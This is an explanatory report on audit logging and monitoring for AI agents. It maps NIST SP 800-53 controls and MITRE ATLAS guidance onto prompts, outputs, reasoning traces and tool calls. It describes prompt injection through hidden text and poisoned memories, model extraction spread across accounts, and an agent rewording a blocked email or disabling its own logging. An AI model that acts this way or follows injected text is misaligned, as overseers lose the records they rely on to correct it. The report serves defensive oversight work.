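# Audit logging of AI systems: recording inputs, outputs and reasoning to detect anomalies and reconstruct incidents

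## Audit logs for AI systems and what they are used for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. Each record in the log describes one event, such as a login, a change to a file or a payment. Organisations keep these logs so that somebody can review them later, and NIST was already publishing advice on them in the 1990s. NIST's definition of an *audit trail* also requires the records to be sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from its beginning to its result. In practice people use the two terms interchangeably.

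The events in an AI system's audit log include the text the model received, the text it produced, any reasoning it wrote out, and the actions it took through other software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an investigator would need all of these. A company's AI agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues claim that companies cannot answer these questions with confidence for most deployed agent systems. Their measurements come from open-source projects and tools they built themselves, so the paper is a better guide to what an audit must establish than to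 how often companies fail to establish it.

### How an agent works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. Everything it can use in a single call must fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Other software fills most of that window with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages in the conversation, and any relevant documents or search results. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the software supplies the history again each time. An output can depend only on the model's training, its settings, and the contents of the context window, so a log that omits those contents leaves investigators without the immediate cause of what the model did.

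A model by itself only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run a function, a command or an outside service. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open-source effort to standardise the data that running software emits, a call to a model results in either a response or a request for a tool. The code around the model, called scaffolding in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. An agent is a model running in such a loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one, until the task ends.

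In the email case, the model's first pass might end in a request to query the customer database. The scaffolding runs the query and adds the returned rows to the model's context window. The model drafts the message on the next pass and calls the tool to send it on a later one. Many models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before an answer or action. This text can contain the plan behind an action, but it may not match the computation that produced the action. The transcript is the full sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results from one run.

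Such a run often involves two organisations: a provider that develops or serves the model, and a deployer that uses it in a product or in its own offices. Neither has all the information about the run, because the provider's servers handle the model's input and output text, while the deployer has the customer database, the mail server and whatever logs those keep.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which comes up constantly in the study of their logs. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The text can be in an email, on a web page or in a tool's description, so the attacker never has to log in to anything. Ezell and colleagues point out that a successful injection can be caused both by the malicious page the agent read and by scaffolding that failed to filter it.

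### Audit records and other telemetry

Telemetry is the data that running software emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides it into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate or the load on a processor. Metrics would probably not have helped with the email, because the agent finished its task without an error and so the task counted as a success.

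In the primer's broad sense, a log consists of timestamped messages from a program. Much of this is debugging output, which developers write for themselves in whatever form suits them and delete when the bug is gone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this output from audit records, which are for auditors, regulators or incident responders who must work out what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps long afterwards and with only partial access to the system. The paper concludes that every record should have the same fixed fields, that every decision should leave a record, and that an auditor should be able to tell whether anyone has altered one. This is an ideal, and recording every decision is hard to achieve in a system that makes many of its decisions in free text. But the paper fairly criticizes what it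 describes as the dominant practice, which is to take the ordinary log stream and tag part of it for compliance.

A single log line also tends to lack context, for instance which request set it off. Engineers deal with this by recording spans and traces. A span is one timed operation. A trace groups all the spans that belong to one task and links each to the operation that started it. For the email, the trace would have a root span for the whole task, with spans beneath it for each call to the model, the database query and the sending of the message. (A trace in this sense has nothing to do with a reasoning trace, an unlucky overlap in vocabulary.)

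A deployer can have detailed traces but no usable audit log, because traces may omit what the model read and wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, recommend recording the number of input and output tokens, but recording the messages and system instructions is opt-in. A deployer who keeps the defaults may therefore know that the model took in 4,000 tokens and wrote 180, but not what the text was.

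A live monitor is a rule, a statistical test or another model that reads telemetry from a running system and raises alerts. It can do this even if the operator deletes the data an hour later. The operator has to keep an audit log for longer, because nobody knows in advance which run will need explaining.

### The three uses and what each demands

NIST's bulletin *Audit Trails* (1997) lists four purposes for audit logs: holding individuals accountable, reconstructing events, detecting intrusions and analysing other problems. For AI systems, these reduce to detecting anomalies, reconstructing incidents, and deterring and attributing misuse. All three use the same records but have different requirements for them.

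Detection means noticing departures from the normal pattern. In NIST's example, one employee in a personnel office prints far more records than the average user, which could mean that the employee is selling personal data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes comparing each agent run with a learned baseline of which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments, and which resources it touches. Speed matters most in detection, because an agent can send an email seconds after fetching the data, and a reviewer who reads the records the next morning can only start assessing the damage. Detailed records are often unnecessary for detection, because the number of customer rows an agent fetched may be enough to raise suspicion without anybody reading the rows.

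Investigators can reconstruct an incident the next day or a year later, but they need a complete log. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. In their terms, the log covers the action, but an auditor cannot recover the action from it. Missing steps between actions do as much harm. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded it and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

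The same authors state the point formally. When a program checks a log against a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval", there are three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, the check is always inconclusive, however many events the log holds. The proof is trivial, as they largely acknowledge, but it means that whoever designs the record format determines, often without noticing, which questions an investigator can answer.

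A complete log is of little use without integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or deleted the records since the system wrote them. NIST warned in 1997 that intruders may modify audit records to hide their activity. An attacker who takes over an AI agent could use the agent's own access to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may hold the full task, the intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes the log itself valuable to attackers.

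Audit logs can deter people from misusing a system. NIST reasons that users are less likely to try to get around a policy if they know that a log will record their actions. This only holds if the log can reliably identify them. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, written for computers that handle classified or sensitive information, calls for enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that acted, or on whose behalf it acted. With AI agents, the hard part is identifying whom the agent acted for. If a company's agent sends every email through one shared account, the mail server's log may be complete and unaltered without identifying anyone.

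Delegation makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of one agent deleting a file at another's request. It recommends that the record of every such exchange include the verified identity of the calling agent, the identity and permissions of the agent that did the work, the time, the outcome, and identifiers that link each subtask to the task that started it. Nian and colleagues describe a longer chain, from user to agent to skill (an add-on that the agent may pick up while running) to tool to outside service. A log kept by the outside service typically contains only the last link in that chain.

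### Why an ordinary application log is not enough

According to NIST's bulletin, an event record should specify when the event occurred, the user, the program or command that started it, and the result. For the email, such a record would accurately show that the mail agent's account successfully sent a message at 2 p.m., but this would not answer any of the company's questions.

Conventional software mostly keeps commands and data separate, so a list of commands explains much of what a program did. A language model receives both as text in the same context window, so a harmful instruction can be part of ordinary text. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agent logs as semi-structured: the logging software fixes some fields, such as the type of operation and the name of the model, while the questions, documents and messages are free text. An injected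 instruction appears in the free text, while the structured fields show the step at which the agent read it as an ordinary, successful reading of a document. A 1997 NIST bulletin suggested that it might be desirable for an email application to record the sender, recipients and length of each message. If the application is an agent that reads the mail, those fields omit the message text, which an investigator would need to find an injected instruction. A full transcript is closer to what NIST called keystroke monitoring, the recording of everything a user types and everything the computer responds, which the bulletin treated as a special case with its own legal questions.

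An investigator cannot count on running an AI system again to see what it did. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and a number called the seed fixes the starting point of the random sequence. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the complete inputs, the exact model version, the seed and the temperature so that investigators can attempt a reconstruction. These details make a reconstruction more likely to succeed, but they do not replace a record of what the model actually produced during the incident. Large distributed systems also have faults that engineers cannot reproduce at will, so the difference from older software is one of degree, but language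 models normally vary from run to run.

The email passed through the deployer's scaffolding, the provider's model service, a database, an outside service and a mail server, each with its own log and identifiers. Unless a shared identifier is passed along with the task, nobody can confidently match the records. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that existing approaches commonly record local activity, such as model and tool calls, but record links between agents and between systems much less consistently. Fewer approaches record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. The review left out industrial documentation, so commercial products may do better or worse. The agent's log may also omit some facts. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent operating a browser, whose log of page snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a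 data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### From a record to an action

The textbook chapter *Auditing*, in *Computer Security: Art and Science*, separates logging, the recording of events, from auditing, the analysis of the records. To stop harm, the person or monitor reviewing the records also has to raise an alert, and somebody with the authority to intervene has to act on it, for instance by withdrawing the agent's credentials or phoning the recipient of an email the agent sent.

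Everyday language doesn't clearly separate these steps. "We log everything" describes only the recording, while "We monitor our agents" may mean that a program reads each record within seconds or that someone checks a dashboard once a week. Each step can also fail even when the earlier ones work. The database query may be logged but never read, a monitor may check it without flagging it, or the alert may go to a queue that nobody on the night shift watches.

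In a 1997 bulletin, NIST wrote that even the best audit trail "is of limited value without timely review". It considered manual review in real time almost never feasible on large multiuser systems because of the volume of records. Automated tools help with the volume, but NIST warned that if a system marks too many events as suspicious, administrators may spend undue time reconstructing events and questioning staff.

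Software can also take the last step by blocking a tool call before it runs, which shortens the path from event to response to a fraction of a second. Nian and colleagues rightly argue that this does not make the log less important. Somebody will want to know why the software blocked an action, and an action it allowed may turn out to be harmful. If a human overrode the block, the company needs to know who did so and what that person saw at the time.

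## What NIST SP 800-53 requires and how it applies to AI systems

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is NIST's main catalogue of security safeguards, which it calls controls. It has separate requirements for recording events, reviewing the records and monitoring a running system. An organisation selects a control, implements it and has somebody assess whether it works. Numbered enhancements strengthen a control, so AU-12(1) is the first enhancement of AU-12. The catalogue has 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. The logging controls are in the Audit and Accountability (AU) family, and the monitoring control, SI-4, is in System and Information Integrity.

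### Who has to comply

US federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them, must follow SP 800-53 under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and FIPS 200. FISMA requires agencies to secure their systems, and FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, directs them to SP 800-53 for the controls. National security systems follow separate rules. An agency rates each of its other systems as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do, and starts from the baseline, which is the set of controls NIST has assigned to that level. AU-12, the control on generating audit records, is in all three baselines, as Open Security Architecture notes. Many other controls are in no baseline, and an agency needs them only if it decides that the risk warrants them.

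SP 800-53 is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another authority makes it binding. A company that sells a hosted language model to federal agencies will probably meet the controls through FedRAMP, which labels its own baselines Class B, C and D, from least to most demanding. States can also impose the controls. Tarleton State University's *AU-12* page, for example, lists 20 July 2023 as Texas's deadline for that control. A bank that runs the same model for its own staff has no duty to follow SP 800-53, though other laws may require it to keep logs.

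Even where a control is binding, NIST leaves much of its content for the organisation to decide. A typical clause has a slot marked "organization-defined", where the organisation fills in the event types, the components or the number of days. Agencies often do this in their own procedures, such as the General Services Administration's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025), which covers the System and Information Integrity family. FedRAMP fills in a few slots for cloud providers and leaves most open. Because an agency makes these choices itself, it can comply with a logging control and still keep records that show little of what a model did.

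FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current logging controls from NIST's Release 5.2.0, and its *System and Information Integrity (SI)* reproduces the current SI-4. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 on 27 August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates and patches. It listed the planned changes on *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a notice page it has kept updated since that year. AU-2 and AU-3 are listed there only because their cross-references changed, and AU-12 and SI-4 are not listed. None of these controls mentions prompts, model outputs or reasoning traces. Applying them to such records is a matter of interpretation, except in a few passages where NIST has written about AI directly.

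### Choosing events and filling in a record

AU-2, Event Logging, requires organisations to decide which events to log. NIST defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a system". The organisation must list the types of event that the system can log (a), consult the other parts of the organisation that need the records (b), and pick the types it will log, stating how often or in what circumstances (c). It must also explain why the selection is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards (d) and revisit the selection at intervals it sets (e). FedRAMP's *Monitoring Logging and Auditing* (2026) similarly requires cloud providers to list the resources and event types they log and to keep that list under persistent review.

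For a language model with retrieval and tools, the first list could include prompts received, documents retrieved, model calls, tool requests, tool results, blocked calls and human approvals. The software around the model can observe all of these, so they fit NIST's definition. A reasoning trace also fits if the provider returns one.

Clause (d) is probably the most useful for AI systems and the easiest to satisfy with boilerplate. A deployer who logs token counts but not the text would have to explain how an investigator could find an injected instruction in the records. To give an honest rationale, the deployer would have to either log the text or concede that the log cannot support that kind of investigation.

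NIST's examples of event types are mostly familiar ones, such as password changes, failed logons and the use of administrative privileges, but they also include query parameters. NIST defines these as criteria that "an individual or automated system submits to a system to retrieve data". An agent's search of a document index or customer database fits this definition closely. A user's prompt fits less well, since it may not ask for data to be retrieved. Enhancement AU-12(4) covers the logging of query parameters for data sets that contain personal information, but no FedRAMP baseline includes it.

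AU-3, Content of Audit Records, lists six things a record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. A record of the email the company's agent sent could meet all six requirements without including any of the message's text. NIST says the outcome may include "event-specific results", which arguably covers a model's output, though NIST's own example is the state of the system's security after the event. NIST mentions recording inputs only to warn that they can reveal personal information.

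An organisation can require prompts and outputs in its audit records through AU-3(1), under which it specifies additional information for the records to contain. FedRAMP includes this enhancement in Classes C and D, so providers at those levels have to specify something, though it does not have to be the text of prompts or outputs. NIST suggests recording the access rules that the system applied and the individual identities of people who use a group account. Recording individual identities suits an agent that acts for a whole department through one account.

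AU-14, Session Audit, is the control in the catalogue closest to keeping full transcripts. It gives designated people the ability to record or view the content of a user's session. NIST advises organisations to activate it only in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular individual, because it can slow systems down and intrude on privacy. They must also consult lawyers about it. None of FedRAMP's baselines include AU-14. A company that stores every agent transcript by default is therefore routinely doing something NIST treats as exceptional. NIST presumably had human users in mind, but agent transcripts can also raise privacy concerns. The agent itself has no privacy to protect, but its transcripts may contain whatever employees typed and whatever it read about customers.

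### Generating the records

AU-12, Audit Record Generation, has three clauses, and applying each one to an AI system involves a choice that NIST has not made.

Clause (a) requires the components that the organisation names to be able to generate records of the event types listed under AU-2(a). Tarleton State University names desktop and laptop computers, servers, and network components such as switches and routers. That list suits an office network, but a deployer who copied it could log the server that runs an agent's scaffolding without logging any calls to the model. For a model with retrieval and tools, the natural components to name are the gateway that receives users' requests, the scaffolding, the model service, the document index, each tool server, and any filter or approval step that can block a call.

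FedRAMP fills in this slot by requiring cloud providers to include at least all system and network components "where audit capability is deployed/available". If a component's tracing software can record messages but has that feature switched off, the capability is arguably still available, which would bring the component into scope. The provider could still leave out the message text under clause (c).

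These requirements are harder to apply when another company runs the model. NIST describes external systems as ones where the organisation has no direct control over how the required controls are implemented. A deployer cannot generate records on the provider's servers, but it can log requests and responses at its own gateway and use the contract to get access to the provider's records. AU-16, Cross-Organizational Audit Logging, covers this kind of coordination. NIST notes there that often only the first system records who made a request, while later systems record only that it came from an authorised individual.

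Clause (b) requires the organisation to let designated people or roles select which event types each component logs. In an AI system, the selectable settings might include whether the scaffolding stores message text, whether it keeps a returned reasoning trace, and whether the index logs the passages it supplied or only their identifiers. These settings change how much detail a record has, whereas the clause refers to event types. Treating "model input captured" as a separate event type resolves this mismatch and makes a named person responsible for turning that logging on or off.

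An AI agent should not manage its own logging. A coding agent that can edit a project's configuration files may also be able to turn off its logging. AU-9(4), which FedRAMP includes in Classes C and D, allows only a subset of privileged users to manage logging. An organisation applying it to agents would have to check what the agents' credentials allow as well as what they are instructed to do.

AU-12(3), which FedRAMP includes only in Class D, adds a requirement that authorised people be able to change what a component logs within a set time. NIST gives near real time, minutes and hours as possible limits. A deployer that usually keeps only metadata could use this to start logging one agent's full text soon after an alert. It would then have the text of later runs, but not of the run that caused the alert.

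AU-12(c) requires records for the event types selected under AU-2(c), with the content set out in AU-3. (NIST's discussion of the clause refers to AU-2(d), apparently a leftover from an earlier revision.) An assessor can test this by running a task with a known number of steps. If the model requests three tool calls and a filter blocks one, the log should contain records of the model call, the two tool calls that ran and the block, provided the organisation selected all those event types. If it did not select blocked calls or reasoning traces, their absence from the log is not a failure under AU-12.

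The basic control also doesn't require anyone to combine the records. AU-12(1), which requires a single audit trail with timestamps that can be reliably related to one another, applies only in Class D. Class C providers must correlate records from different repositories under AU-6(3). Neither enhancement applies in Class B, so an agent's gateway, database and mail server could each keep compliant records that nobody can confidently put in order.

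### Review, protection and retention

AU-6 requires the organisation to review its records at a frequency it sets, look for inappropriate or unusual activity as it has defined it, report the findings, and adjust the level of review when the risk changes. A weekly review complies if the organisation set a weekly frequency. The enhancement AU-6(8) adds full-text analysis of privileged commands on a separate system. NIST explains that this means examining a command together with its parameters, not only its name. This matters for agents because the misuse of an email tool, for example, may be visible only in the recipient and body of the message. No FedRAMP baseline includes this enhancement.

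AU-9 requires the organisation to protect records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. AU-11 requires the organisation to keep records for a period it chooses, long enough to support investigations and meet legal requirements. FedRAMP assigns no number of days to AU-11, so the control itself does not require a year of AI logs.

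### Monitoring the running system

SI-4, System Monitoring, covers how an organisation monitors a system while it is running. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4*, distinguishes monitoring at a system's external interfaces from monitoring inside it. Organisations can monitor by "observing audit activities in real time" or by observing other things, such as access patterns. The records produced under AU-12 are therefore one possible input to this monitoring.

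Clause (a) covers unauthorised connections and attacks, with the organisation defining the monitoring objectives for attacks. For an AI system, those objectives could include detecting prompt injection, attempts to extract the model or its system prompt, and bulk disclosure of data through a tool. An unauthorised connection could be an agent contacting a tool server that nobody approved.

Clause (b) requires the organisation to identify unauthorised use, such as an employee having the company's agent look up a neighbour's records. It is less clear whether the clause covers an agent that uses valid credentials to do something nobody asked for. The better reading is that it does, because an agent's authority extends only as far as its task. A strict assessor might conclude that it does not, since there is no intruder and the account had permission. The control does not settle the question,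 so a deployer would do well to state its own position in its monitoring objectives.

Clause (c) requires the organisation to place monitoring at strategic points to collect essential information, and at ad hoc points to track particular kinds of transaction. A network sensor between an agent and a hosted model will usually see encrypted traffic, which shows the volume and destination but not the text. FedRAMP includes SI-4(10), an enhancement on making encrypted traffic visible, in Class D. It is often simpler to put the monitor in the gateway or the scaffolding, where the text is readable. A monitor between the model and its tools can also examine an action before it happens. An organisation might use ad hoc monitoring to track every email an agent sends with an attachment during the first month after it gets that ability.

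Clause (d) requires the organisation to analyse detected events and anomalies. Clause (e) requires it to change the level of monitoring when the risk changes. An agent's risk could change overnight if it gets a new tool or a new model version. Clause (g) requires the organisation to pass monitoring information to the people it has named.

Clause (f) requires the organisation to obtain a legal opinion on its monitoring. Conventional monitoring can often rely on addresses, accounts and volumes, but detecting prompt injection requires reading conversations, including employees' questions about medical conditions and customers' complaints. A legal opinion on network monitoring probably does not cover this, so an assessor should check the opinion's scope.

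Several enhancements that matter for agents start at Class C, including near real-time analysis under SI-4(2), alerts under SI-4(5) and the analysis of outbound traffic for covert data exfiltration under SI-4(18). Others, such as SI-4(9) on testing the monitoring tools, are in no FedRAMP baseline. The omission of SI-4(9) is surprising for AI systems, because testers can check whether a monitor works with little effort by planting a harmless injected instruction and waiting for the alert.

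### How a system can satisfy AU-12 and fail SI-4

Suppose the company with the email agent has named its gateway, scaffolding, customer database and mail server as components. It has selected model calls, document retrievals, database queries and sent emails as event types, and a designated administrator controls the settings. An assessor runs a test task, finds every expected record with all six items from AU-3, and passes the company on AU-12. The company's written monitoring objectives include detecting prompt injection and bulk disclosure of customer data, but its only monitor scans network traffic for malware.

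The agent opens a document containing a hidden instruction, fetches 4,000 customer rows and emails them to an outside address. The log records every step as a success. Nobody reads the records until the weekly review that the company chose under AU-6, days after the data was sent. The company fails SI-4(a) because it never monitored for the attacks listed in its own objectives, and it fails SI-4(d) because nobody analysed what happened. The assessor was still right to pass AU-12, because it requires only that records be generated, and other controls cover reviewing them.

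Clause (a) of SI-4 requires an organisation to detect attacks in line with objectives it writes itself, so the company might also have had a case for passing much of SI-4 if it had left prompt injection and data disclosure out of its objectives. An assessor should therefore read the objectives before looking at the monitor. The company might instead satisfy SI-4 but fail AU-12 if its monitor inspected each tool call in memory and blocked the suspicious ones but kept no records.

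NIST expects assessors to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, so a written policy is only part of the evidence. In the table below, the second column summarizes NIST's requirements, and the third and fourth columns are interpretation.

| Clause | NIST's requirement | Reading for a language model with retrieval and tools | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
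|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2(a), (b) | List the event types the system can log; consult others who need the records | Prompts, retrievals, model calls, tool calls, blocked calls, approvals | Event list; notes of consultation with security and privacy staff |
| AU-2(c) | Select the types to log, and when | Decide which events need full text and which need only metadata | Selection list compared with the live settings |
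| AU-2(d), (e) | Justify the selection; review it | Show that the records could explain a prompt injection | Written rationale; a practice investigation; date of the last review |
| AU-3 | Establish six facts in each record | Identify the agent and the person it acted for | Sample records from a single run |
| AU-12(a) | Provide logging capability on named components | Gateway, scaffolding, model service, index, tool servers, filters | Component list compared with an architecture diagram |
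| AU-12(b) | Let designated people select event types for each component | Settings for message text and reasoning traces, out of the agent's reach | Permissions; an attempt to change a setting with the agent's credentials |
| AU-12(c) | Generate the selected records with AU-3 content | A record for every selected event, including failures | Test run with a known number of calls |
| AU-6 | Review, report and adjust | Examine the arguments of tool calls as well as their names | Dated reviews, findings and follow-up |
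| AU-9 | Protect records and logging tools; send alerts | Deny the agent permission to alter its own log | A refused deletion and the resulting alert |
| AU-11 | Keep records for a set period | Align the periods of deployer and provider | Retrieval of a run from near the end of the period |
| SI-4(a) | Detect attacks and unauthorised connections | Prompt injection, bulk disclosure, unapproved tool servers | Monitoring objectives; an alert from a planted injection |
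| SI-4(b) | Identify unauthorised use | Compare the agent's actions with its assigned task | Detection rules and flagged cases |
| SI-4(c) | Place monitoring at strategic and ad hoc points | Gateway, the path from model to tools, outbound connections | Data-flow diagram with the monitoring points marked |
| SI-4(d) | Analyse events and anomalies | Examine unusual sequences of tool calls | Closed alerts with times and reasons |
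| SI-4(e) | Adjust monitoring to risk | Monitor more closely after a new tool or model version | Change history for the agent and its monitor |
| SI-4(f) | Obtain a legal opinion | Cover the reading of conversations | The opinion, with its date and scope |
| SI-4(g) | Give monitoring information to named people | Include somebody who can suspend the agent | Recipient list; a test alert at night |

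### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is preparing guidance that could replace some of this interpretation. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a set of controls adapted to a particular kind of system, which an organisation can apply on top of a baseline. The project's page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases: generative AI such as language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers.

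NIST's work is furthest along for predictive AI, for which it issued an annotated outline in January 2026 as workshop material (NIST, 2026). The outline uses two examples, a system that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes that the system has moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. The outline lists controls that need additions for AI. NIST proposes including AU-2, AU-6 and SI-4, and the outline includes draft text for SI-4(2), the enhancement on near real-time analysis. AU-3, AU-9, AU-11 and AU-12 are not on the list.

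The controls missing from the overlay still apply, because the assumed baseline already contains them. But the baseline also contains AU-2 and AU-6, which the overlay does list, so NIST seems to think that choosing events and reviewing records need AI-specific advice more than generating the records does. This is weak evidence, as NIST states that the list is incomplete. Leaving AU-3 out of the overlay for generative AI as well would be harder to defend, because a record can meet AU-3's six requirements without including any of the text that the model read or wrote.

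The draft text for SI-4(2) goes further than the controls themselves. Monitoring tools would track interactions with the data sets and algorithms used in training, and "all activity associated with the model once deployed". Automated methods would identify attempts to corrupt the model or mislead it with crafted inputs. They would also detect activity outside the established parameters for the model's responses, which may indicate that an attacker is trying to extract information about the model. The text would plausibly cover a language model's prompts and outputs, but it mentions neither prompts nor reasoning traces. It is also only discussion text in an early draft for a different kind of AI.

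The outline's draft advice on AC-6, the control that limits users to the access they need, also covers non-human identities, including AI agents. It suggests that organisations consider unique, unshared identities for training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them. Giving every deployed agent its own identity would make the last item in AU-3, the identities associated with an event, much more informative.

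NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. Separate volumes on generative AI, developers and agents were to follow during 2026 and 2027, with final versions of the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep their old names. SP 800-53 already uses SI for System and Information Integrity, so "SI controls" can now mean two things. The project page, as updated on 20 October, lists no public draft of the predictive AI volume and no draft overlay for language models or agents.

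## What MITRE ATLAS, EU law and other guidance ask for

Under NIST's controls, each organisation decides whether to include prompts and model outputs in its audit log. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) asks for both. MITRE is a US non-profit that does research for the federal government, and ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. EU law requires logs only for some systems. An international group of researchers has asked for more detailed records than either ATLAS or EU law.

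### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS is organized like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or getting data out. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. Each technique has a number and a maturity label, ranging from "feasible" for attacks shown in research to "realized" for those used in real attacks. Case studies describe incidents and security exercises step by step, with the technique used at each step. MITRE also lists mitigations and links each to the techniques it should help against.

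ATLAS helps a company decide which attacks to worry about, while a standard such as SP 800-53 supplies the safeguards. ATLAS has no baselines or assessors, and nobody certifies companies against it. MITRE also uses its own judgment to link mitigations to techniques, and gives no measurements of how often a mitigation works.

The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. They also report that one phase of a project with 16 companies, which ended with the April 2026 updates, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 10 mitigations. A company that bases its logging on ATLAS should therefore record which release it used.

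### What AML.M0024 asks for

The ATLAS mitigation on logging is AML.M0024, AI Telemetry Logging, which MITRE created in March 2025 and last modified on 30 June 2026. MITRE asks organisations to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, MITRE also asks for logs of the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions, their data access and tool use, the installation commands they run, and their identity.

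Installation commands matter mainly for coding agents, which may install a software package during a task. If the package turns out to be malicious, investigators can see from the logged command which package the agent requested and on which machine.

The entry is one paragraph of advice. It doesn't specify a format, a retention period or who should read the records, and it doesn't mention protecting them from alteration. It also doesn't mention reasoning traces, so the "intermediate steps" of decisions could mean the model's written reasoning or just the sequence of its actions.

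"Inputs" could mean only what the user typed or everything in the context window, including documents the agent fetched. Only the broader reading makes sense for agents, because MITRE links the entry to indirect prompt injection, where the malicious text arrives in a fetched document.

MITRE also covers recording and monitoring in a single entry, while NIST has separate controls for them (AU-12 for recording and SI-4 for monitoring). MITRE says only that monitoring the logs can help, so a company could store every log without reviewing any and still claim to have followed most of the advice.

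The entry's last point is that logging can discourage attackers who want to stay undetected. As with NIST's version of this argument, this applies only to people identifiable from the log, not to someone who plants an instruction on a web page.

### Five attacks and the records they would leave

MITRE links AML.M0024 to 18 techniques and sub-techniques. It describes each link in one sentence, usually stating that logging can help identify the attack, but mostly doesn't specify which record would do so.

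**AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040).** Software uses an inference API to send input to a model and receive its output. An attacker may have legitimate access to one, for instance as a paying customer. Logging the account, time, input and output of each request would record this access, but it wouldn't distinguish the attacker from other customers if the queries are ordinary. If other evidence later points to the account, the provider can use the logs to look up every request made from it.

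**Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024).** The attacker queries a model to extract private information. MITRE lists three versions: testing whether particular data was in the training set, reconstructing training data from the confidence scores the model returns, and collecting enough answers to train a copy of the model. Copying may show up as one account sending a very large number of unusually varied queries. The provider can see this pattern only if it can group queries by account. To investigate a reconstruction attack, the provider would also need the confidence scores, which a log of text answers doesn't include.

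An attacker who spreads the queries over hundreds of accounts may leave nothing distinctive in the logs. In one case study, researchers at Berkeley used the public interfaces of machine translation services to build a copy of near-production quality. Their queries were presumably sentences to translate, like any other user's. The attacker also trains the copy offline, where the provider has no logs. MITRE D3FEND, a separate catalogue of defences, does not yet help with this technique. Its entry for *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* has no defined artifacts, the digital objects a defender might examine.

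**LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051).** A log of the full text of the context window, with the source of each passage, would reveal this attack. In a case study of ChatGPT, researchers hid instructions in an email or document, using white text on a white background or microscopic type, so that the user could not see them but the model could process them. A log of the extracted text would contain the instructions, while a screenshot might not show them. The log is less help if an instruction reads like normal business, such as a request to copy the auditor on a message, because a reviewer would have little reason to question it.

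The hidden instructions also made ChatGPT save memories containing instructions to take the attacker's chosen actions in later conversations. A log of a later conversation could include the memory without the email it came from. MITRE covers this in another mitigation, Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), where it asks organisations to record the source of every memory update. MITRE does not link AML.M0024 to memory poisoning.

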